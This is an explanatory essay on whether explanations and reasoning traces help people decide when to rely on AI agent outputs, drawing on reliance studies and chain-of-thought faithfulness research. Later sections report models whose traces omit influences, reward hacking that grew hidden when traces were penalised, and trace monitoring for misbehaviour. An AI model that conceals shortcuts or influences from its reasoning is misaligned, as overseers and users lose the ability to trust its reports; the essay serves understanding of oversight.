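# Explaining what an AI agent did so that people can decide whether to trust its output

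## What makes an explanation useful for deciding whether to rely on an output?

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps on a person's behalf, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It then returns an output, which may be an answer, a report, a file, a code change, or a completed action such as a booking. Agents make mistakes, and the person who set the task has usually not watched the work, so they have to decide afterwards whether to rely on the result. Most products attach some account of what the agent did, or why. Research on whether such accounts help predates today's agents. It grew out of explainable AI, a field that tries to make machine-learning predictions understandable to people, and its results are mixed at best. People who see an explanation often agree with the machine more, whether or not the machine is right.

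Suppose a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old expects to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year, and a parent asks an agent how much annual passes would save over day tickets. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a web-browsing agent on this task in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, and ten of the twelve finished attempts ended in a wrong answer. If the agent replies that passes would save $85, the parent can't tell from the figure alone whether it is right. The agent may have counted admission for a toddler who gets in free, used weekday prices for weekend visits, or chosen a pass that covers only one adult.

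### What can come with the answer

Quite a few things could stand next to the $85:

- a reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought, which might run to pages and include prices that the model considered and dropped;
- a reasoning summary, a shortened version of that text, which is what most commercial products show;
- an action log, the step-by-step record of pages opened, clicks, commands and results;
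- an after-the-fact explanation, a justification that the model generates once the answer already exists;
- sources, such as a link to the aquarium's price page;
- a confidence figure, such as "90% sure";
- a list of assumptions, for instance that the younger child enters free and that all four visits fall on weekends.

Products combine these kinds of explanation. Magentic-UI, the agent in the aquarium tests, shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots of the browser, and a final summary with the answer.

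An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. It can be plausible without being faithful. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) used such explanations in *My, my, how can I resist you?* Their 80 participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw predictions from a supposed AI. Half of the participants also saw a rationale for each prediction. To make each rationale, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to write as if that line had mattered most. The rationales read smoothly but had no connection with the predictions, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time.

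Engineers designed much of this material for themselves. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, notes that systems that show the full record of actions and reasoning mostly serve developers who are debugging or analysing failures. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) likewise finds that surveys of the field treat such records as an engineering artefact. A developer who learns that the agent opened the same page forty times can fix the problem for all future runs. An auditor looks for patterns over many cases, such as whether a lending system treats one group of applicants worse than another. The parent has a single figure and is deciding whether to buy passes, and a log that is very useful to the developer can be nearly worthless for that decision.

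### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Asking people whether they trust the agent does not show whether an explanation helps them decide when to rely on its output. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is the act of using the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, adds that trust is a broad impression of a system, whereas reliance happens case by case. The two can also move in opposite directions. Spillner and colleagues found that the people who read the made-up Eurovision rationales followed the AI's suggestions less often than the others did but reported trusting it more, although only 31 of the 80 filled in the trust questionnaire.

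The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this definition "outcome-graded" and object that nobody can apply it until the result is known, and that it can grade identical decisions differently. If two loan applications look exactly alike and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, then following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would rather grade the strategy, so that a person relies appropriately by going with whichever party, human or AI, is expected to do better on the case. Their objection is fair for a single decision, but this kind of luck mostly averages out over many outputs with known answers,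 and counting outcomes is still the practical way to compare explanations.

In a hypothetical example, a person judges 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, first with no explanation, then with explanation A, and then with explanation B.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 12 | 18 | 6 |
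| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 | 82 |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | about 16% | about 19% | about 8% |
| Discrimination (d′) | about 0.59 | about 0.36 | about 1.56 |

Correct decisions are the right outputs accepted plus the wrong ones rejected, so 64 + 8 = 72 with no explanation. The last row measures discrimination, meaning how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones, apart from any general leaning towards yes or no. The formula is

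d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the acceptance rate for right outputs, F is the acceptance rate for wrong ones, and z turns a rate into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve (so a rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 80% becomes about 0.84). With no explanation, H is 80% and F is 60%, which gives 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. With A the rates are 95% and 90%, giving 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. With B they are 85% and 30%, and since 30% lies below the middle its z-score is negative: 1.04 + 0.52 = 1.56. Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

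Explanation A increases the number of correct decisions, but the person now catches only 2 of the 20 errors, down from 8. A mainly gets the person to accept more outputs, which helps because most of them are right. Someone who accepted all 100 outputs unread would make 80 correct decisions, more than the reader of A. Whether A is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with no explanation, A leads to 12 fewer wrong rejections and 6 more wrong acceptances, so it does net harm if a wrong acceptance is more than twice as bad as a wrong rejection. For the parent, a wrong rejection probably means ten minutes of redoing sums, and a wrong acceptance means buying passes that save nothing.

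The formula comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes looking at the oversight of AI outputs in the same way. The theory also has a measure of a person's general leaning towards yes or no, −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a more negative value means the person says yes more readily. In the invented example, it is about −0.55 with no explanation, −1.46 with A and −0.26 with B.

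In real data, discrimination tends to be weak. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.43. Four of the datasets also had versions with explanations, 16 in all, and these showed no clear overall rise in discrimination. People also switched too rarely, since the AI was right 77% of the time. An explanation like A would therefore have improved their scores without helping them recognise when the AI fails.

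*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some alone and some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A recommendation without an explanation shifted people's leaning, so that they wanted less evidence before saying yes, and the estimated shift was larger when an explanation was added. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the explanation had no effect. Here d′ measures skill at spotting the theme rather than at spotting bad advice, but it separates skill from leaning in the same way.

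### Explanations that mostly raise agreement

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the main early evidence that real explanations behave like A. Several earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together. In one study, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often, even a bad explanation, will raise their accuracy.

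The researchers chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Across the studies, 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time, or answered logic questions from the law-school admission test, with help from one that was right 65% of the time. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a telling passage. For the logic questions, it was a short supporting argument, which a researcher had prepared for every option, right or wrong.

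AI help improved accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were 89% accurate, compared with 82% for people without help and 84% for the AI alone. Adding explanations made no measurable difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks (on beer reviews, it was 88% with highlighted words). On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other. On book reviews, however, explaining a wrong recommendation improved accuracy by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to see, so participants may have learned to discount its recommendations.

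*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. People with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23), where g is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Results did depend on which of the two was better at the task. The paper cites an experiment that used one design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. On identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task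 are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, people who give an agent a task because they can't do it well themselves may also be poor at judging when to overrule it.

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI only, using AI agents to search for and read the studies, and covered 420 papers. The overall pattern held: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This time, though, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Explanations may have improved, but the analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. Explanation A would also produce a gain over people alone when the AI performs better than the person, so the comparison cannot show whether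 explanations helped people tell good outputs from bad ones or just persuaded them to accept the AI's output.

### The cost of checking

Why would a person read an explanation and still miss the error? A simple model helps. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, q the chance that a check would expose the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of checking, meaning the time, effort and skill that it takes to find out. Checking pays when

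p × q × L > c.

Suppose the parent puts the chance of a mistake at one in five, expects a mistake to cost about $100, and would catch it half the time by checking. The check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 = $10. If the parent values an hour at $30, spending three minutes on the aquarium's price page costs $1.50 and is well worth it, but spending forty minutes in the action log costs $20, more than the check is worth.

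An explanation can help by lowering c, for example with a link that opens at the right price. It can also help by raising q. If it states that the agent counted both children as paying visitors, a parent who knows that toddlers enter free can spot the error. No explanation of a finished output can change p, because the output is already right or wrong, but it can change the reader's estimate of p. This is probably how explanation A does harm. If a fluent justification lowers the parent's estimate from 20% to 5%, the check appears to be worth only $2.50, so the parent skips a ten-minute check that costs $5 and would have been worth doing. The model omits some factors, such as checks that raise false alarms, and nobody multiplies these numbers in their head.

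In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people overrely on AI when checking its output doesn't seem worth the effort, a choice they make largely without noticing. Earlier research had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse unless something, such as a prompt to think first, forced people to engage. In their five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, which was right 80% of the time, and showed its proposed path as the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

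In the first study, highlighting the path made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which are tedious to solve unaided. When the same route appeared as a written list of turns ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than they did with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. A version that coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall brought overreliance to zero, though only 15 people saw it. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was fifty cents rather than one cent. In terms of the model, the highlighting lowered c, the blue colouring raised q and the bonus raised L.

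Explanations are easy to check in the mazes, however, because the path is a complete proof and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. An agent's answer about aquarium passes has no proof that is as easy to check unless somebody builds one.

### Explanations as evidence

Fok and Weld generalised this, claiming that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to confirm. Most explanations in the research literature instead show which features or words influenced the model, which describes how it decided but not whether it was right. Highlighting text only sometimes helps people verify an answer. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia settles it. If the question is whether a film review is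 favourable, highlighting the praise in the first paragraph proves little, because the verdict may come at the end.

In support of their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's output, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a benefit from the explanation. In three of those, the person and AI together also beat either alone, but they did just as well when the person saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. The split is clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published, so the list illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

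In one of Fok and Weld's thought experiments, a person wants to know which of three exits has the shortest route, and the AI draws the route to the exit it recommends. Fok and Weld expect this to help little, because the person would still have to work out the other two routes. Drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would help. The aquarium question of whether passes save money also requires a comparison. A link to the price of the pass lets the parent check only half of the answer. The parent also needs the day-ticket prices and a note of who pays.

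A faulty explanation also does not show that the answer is wrong, just as a proposed path that goes through a wall does not show that the maze has no way out. The parent who finds a mistake in the agent's sums knows that the $85 saving is unsupported, but has to redo the sums to learn the true saving.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A two-line sum with links to both prices helps the parent even if the agent guessed the figure first and wrote the sum afterwards. They grant that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system is good at. Verification is harder when an agent reports on its own conduct. If the agent writes that it compared every type of pass, the parent can't confirm that from the price page and needs a faithful record of the agent's actions.

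People also don't always check an output when they have the chance. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability score. For three of the applicants, the researchers had lowered the score by 40%. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had counted towards the score, and for those three applicants the bars were wrong in the same direction as the score. Participants could have spotted the errors by comparing the charts with the CVs. In one case, the chart showed the applicant's final grade counting heavily against them, although the CV showed an above-average grade. The people with charts reported understanding the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but when the score was wrong, their ratings stayed closer to it than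 those of the people without charts.

### Why satisfied readers prove little

Product teams often judge explanations by asking users how they liked them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether such ratings can be used to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 people in the United States at what age imaginary couples and single people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to get the most from it. Everyone practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, and then completed ten test cases without help.

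During practice, one group of 63 participants got no explanations. Another got "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but add no information. For example, one said that filing at 70 brings this individual the most benefits in the long run, which the participant already knew from the answer. The third group got "actionable" explanations, which gave a reason that also applies to other cases, such as that this person will live long and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments.

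On the test, the group with actionable explanations was off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. The difference between actionable explanations and none was not quite significant (p = 0.07), although the actionable group earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Placebic explanations did no better than none. Yet the placebic and actionable groups rated their satisfaction with the AI and its explanations equally, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. For their ratings of satisfaction with the practice round and of how much the explanations seemed to explain, the data established neither a difference nor a match.

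The experiment offers no direct evidence about catching wrong outputs, because it tested what people had learned and the answers they saw during practice were always correct. Its results do make satisfaction ratings a poor guide for choosing which explanation to show. For example, an agent could tell the parent that annual passes offer better value to families who visit often, which sounds helpful but would read the same if the $85 were wrong.

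## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its output?

Experiments since 2023 have found that reasoning traces are a patchy record of how a model reached its answer. They leave out things that changed the answer, and some contain errors that made no difference to it. A parent who doubts the agent's $85 may therefore not learn from the trace where the figure came from, even if it reads like a careful person's notes, with the problem restated and a sum corrected after the word "wait". On long problems, though, models often fail without the written steps, so at least part of the text must contribute to the answer in those cases.

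### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed series of calculations, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model writes its trace this way first, and then its answer. The trace can influence the answer because it is part of the text the model uses to produce the answer. But the text doesn't include the calculations that produced each token.

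Training doesn't fix this. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, using the model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The model writes a trace and an answer to a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question. Training then makes texts that end in right answers more likely. The program doesn't check the trace, so an attempt that reaches the right number by sound steps earns the same reward as one that reaches it by muddled steps and a lucky guess.

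An early version of the DeepSeek model mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning, so the company trained it further on curated English examples to make the reasoning readable. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this made the answers less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of the reasoning steps.

Models can do some useful computation without leaving readable steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measured how much models gain from filler tokens, meaning extra text with no content. Filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic problems and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained little on the arithmetic problems and nothing on the multiplication, so this ability varies between models.

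### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, so they introduce a known cause and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the missing part. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

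Both studies predate today's reasoning models. Chen and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young extended their test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Young's version uses 498 multiple-choice questions and goes like this:

1. The researcher asks the question without a hint and records the answer, say B.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say D. One hint states that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believes the answer is D.
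3. If the answer moves from B to D, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

Young found 10,276 answers influenced by hints, of which 7,161 (69.7%) came with an acknowledgement of the hint. This rate doesn't measure how often hints change answers. For DeepSeek-R1, hints changed the answer in 41.2% of runs, and the trace acknowledged them in 74.8% of those cases, so in roughly one in ten hinted runs the answer changed and the trace didn't acknowledge the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter test, keeping only questions that the model first got right and making them open-ended so that the model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

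Chen and colleagues had found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's results for five of the 12 models show why such figures should be read with care. The second column gives the rates from the main method, which used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and the third gives the rates from a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. The last column shows how often the final answer, which the user reads, contained a keyword for the hint.

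| Model | Trace acknowledges hint, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Same, keywords and panel | Final answer mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging them, and possible updates to the model. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the main measure and first by the alternative. Traces acknowledged the professor hint 53.9% of the time by one method and 97.3% by the other. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on what the professor believed. So no single percentage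 describes how faithful a model is, and rates from different studies shouldn't be combined into one ranking. On the main measure, however, every model in both studies left out a sizeable share of influences, from about 10% to 75%.

The last column probably matters more to people who read only the answer. On average, a keyword for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces and about 28.6% of the final answers. These are rough counts, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. An explanation in the answer can therefore leave out an influence that appears in the trace.

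### Influences that nobody planted in the question

Besides the user's question, an agent reads web pages, emails and files, any of which can sway it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning traces record this kind of influence in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model sees a sign of the user's political leaning, either in the user's message or in tool output such as the user's emails or browsing history. For the answers that followed the user's leaning, the researchers counted how many traces stated an intention to tailor the answer to it.

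All 15 open-weight models stated this less often when the sign came through a tool than when it came in a message, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw material, such as a chain of emails, than when a summary spelled it out. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 points. The design can't prove that the sign caused each answer, although the researchers kept only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without it. This is a problem for people who let an agent read their inbox before advising them, because the trace is least likely to mention the influences they are least likely to know about.

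Models also produce unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model might answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", with an argument for each. At least one of the arguments is wrong, but a person who sees only one of them can't see the contradiction. Models that write a trace before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

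Models also differ in what their traces reveal. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks that required models to stick to a source document. In Claude Sonnet's case, 65.1% of traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from the source. GPT-4o's most common failure was a trace that discussed the document's structure and gave no sign of any departure. A person who read one of those Claude Sonnet traces could at least find out what had happened.

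### What happens when training penalises the trace

The training described above ignores the trace, but developers can also reward or penalise its wording. For example, they might penalise plans to cheat in order to improve the model's behaviour, but the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it.

Google found by accident that a model's written reasoning can leave out shortcuts the model takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), in a passage quoted in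 *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail about the run, which was small and not used in any product. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

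If the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80. Most shortcuts were therefore still discussed in the trace, but someone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

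Less direct pressures can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that, under a common training setting that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, models learned to cheat while their traces described an honest attempt to solve the problem. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues' training made models exploit hints more often, the traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

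### Are traces reasoning at all?

Kambhampati and colleagues go further than the hint studies. They object to the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking", and prefer "intermediate tokens". They think the text helps the model reach right answers, but that people have no good grounds for reading it as an account of how the model reached them. Passages may make sense as reasoning only because the model learned from human writing.

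The researchers' best evidence comes from special-purpose models they trained to solve mazes. Each maze in the training data came with the correct path and the steps that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, took to find it. Because A* follows strict rules, a program can check whether the steps a model writes are valid and lead to the path it gives, which nobody can do for long reasoning in ordinary English. The validity of a model's steps was only loosely related to whether its path was correct. The researchers then trained more models on data that paired each maze with the steps for a different maze. These models found the correct path about as often as the first ones, and sometimes more often. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern rather than from what the steps meant.

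The same group got a similar result with ordinary language models on question answering. Models they trained on wrong reasoning paired with right answers did even better than models they trained on correct reasoning. A long trace can also mislead readers who take length as a sign of thoroughness. When given an open grid with no walls, a model trained on difficult mazes often failed and wrote extremely long working, sometimes until it ran out of space.

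These experiments show that a trace can raise accuracy without making sense, but not that the traces of commercial models make no sense. The maze models wrote nonsense because the researchers had trained them on nonsense, and a model that learned from sound worked examples may well rely on sound steps. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their argument. A search or a click has an effect outside the model, so a record that the agent opened the aquarium's price page describes something that happened, while the sentence "let me check the prices carefully" may not.

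The main reply to the hint tests is that models can't do some tasks without writing out steps. A model can do only a fixed number of calculations in sequence for each token, so when a chain of dependent steps is long enough, it has to write down intermediate results and work from them. Suppose the agent adds up four visits for two adults and a child at weekend prices, and then compares the total with three kinds of pass. If it can't do all that without writing, the $85 saving depends on the subtotals in the trace, and a wrong subtotal will probably make the saving wrong. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting errors into the written steps and checking whether the text that follows goes wrong too, and finds that how much the steps matter depends on the difficulty of the task. Hint tests involve an easy task. A model can copy an answer from a professor without writing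 any steps, so the trace can leave out the copying without affecting the result.

This reply seems right within limits, and it explains why Lanham and colleagues saw such differences between tasks. But the filler results show that some models can do part of the work without writing it out, and a model that can do more per token needs to write less. Even when the sums in a trace are real, they may not reveal why the agent did them. The trace could contain every subtotal but no sign that the agent picked a particular pass because an advertisement on the page called it the best value.

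Traces can also help detect misbehaviour, even if they aren't a full account of how a model reached its output. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the traces of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks, and flag signs of reward hacking. This could work far better than monitoring only the actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model, GPT-4o. A monitor can read thousands of pages at low cost and pass suspicious cases to a person. It is useful as long as misbehaviour often shows up in the text, even if it misses some cases. The parent, however, has one trace and little time, and needs to know whether the output is correct. A trace with no suspicious plans may still contain the wrong ticket price.

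The gaps that Gema and colleagues measured also affect monitors. Seeing the trace helped GPT-5.6-Luna detect that a model had tailored its answer to the user's preference when that preference appeared in the user's message, but gave no detectable help when the preference came through a tool. The trace helped GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker monitor, in both cases.

### What users actually see

Users of the main commercial products don't see raw traces. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. Developers who build on Claude can get a summary written by a different model. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is off unless the developer requests it. Anthropic also offers a beta setting that returns only the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls.

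Under a similar policy, OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Its guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that raw traces are available for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released for others to run, but not for the models it hosts. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Google also withholds raw traces, and that all three companies cite proprietary concerns. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, shows the full trace, which can run to pages even for a simple problem.

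A summary makes the reasoning short enough to read, and Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they can omit a lot. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that one covered only the formatting of the answer and left out all the mathematics. Even an accurate summary can't reveal an influence on the output that is missing from the trace, and the summarising model may also omit influences that the trace includes.

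The most useful line in the trace for the parent might be a passing remark that the website is unclear about whether a two-year-old pays, so the agent will assume yes. The parent would probably never reach that line in a long trace, and a summary such as "compared day tickets with annual passes for the family" would be accurate but omit it.

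## Do people judge outputs better after reading the reasoning?

Reading the reasoning sometimes helps people judge outputs better, though often not by much. It can help even if it leaves out what produced the answer, because whether a sum is correct, for example, doesn't depend on how it was done. In the few experiments on this, the reasoning helped most when it was short and readers could check each step. When readers couldn't check the steps, the gains were small and uncertain, and part of the effect was that people accepted answers more often.

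### Judging answers that people can't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose problems that participants knew enough to follow but mostly not enough to solve. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian entrance exam for engineering students. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

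The researchers assigned 125 people at random to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other groups saw the answer with one of these:

- the full reasoning trace;
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, which another model, GPT-4o-mini, had written;
- a one-sided justification of up to 250 words, from a model with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't;
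- arguments for and against the answer, up to 250 words each, from the same model.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers | d′ | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
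| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The percentages come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the signal detection formulas. A more negative leaning means people were more willing to say yes.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted many more of the right ones. Measured by d′, they told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read arguments for and against, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong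 ones. Palod and colleagues also say that only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but the summary also had both effects, to a smaller degree.

The clearer difference between the trace and the two-sided arguments is that the trace made people more willing to accept the AI's output, and the arguments didn't. Which is better depends on how often the AI is right. If the same acceptance rates held for an agent that is right 80 times in 100, a person reading traces would accept about six more right outputs than a person reading the arguments, and between one and two more wrong ones. The arguments would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong output did about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

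Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, and the paper gives no significance tests. The gap in d′ between the trace and the bare answer is 0.42, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, by a rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent. The results suggest that explanations help a little, but they are too uncertain to establish this, let alone rank the four kinds. Oddly, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw justifications written to defend any answer, right or wrong, than when they saw no explanation. The defences of wrong answers may have been more strained, or the difference may be noise.

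The paper's worked example shows that some of the text was little help to readers without the relevant maths. DeepSeek-R1 gives the right answer to an integral. The case against this answer is that someone could misapply a symmetry rule or forget a factor of one half. The model did neither, but only a reader who could follow the calculus would know that.

### What readers knew, and what they found helpful

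Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The figures below are the share of answers they then judged correctly.

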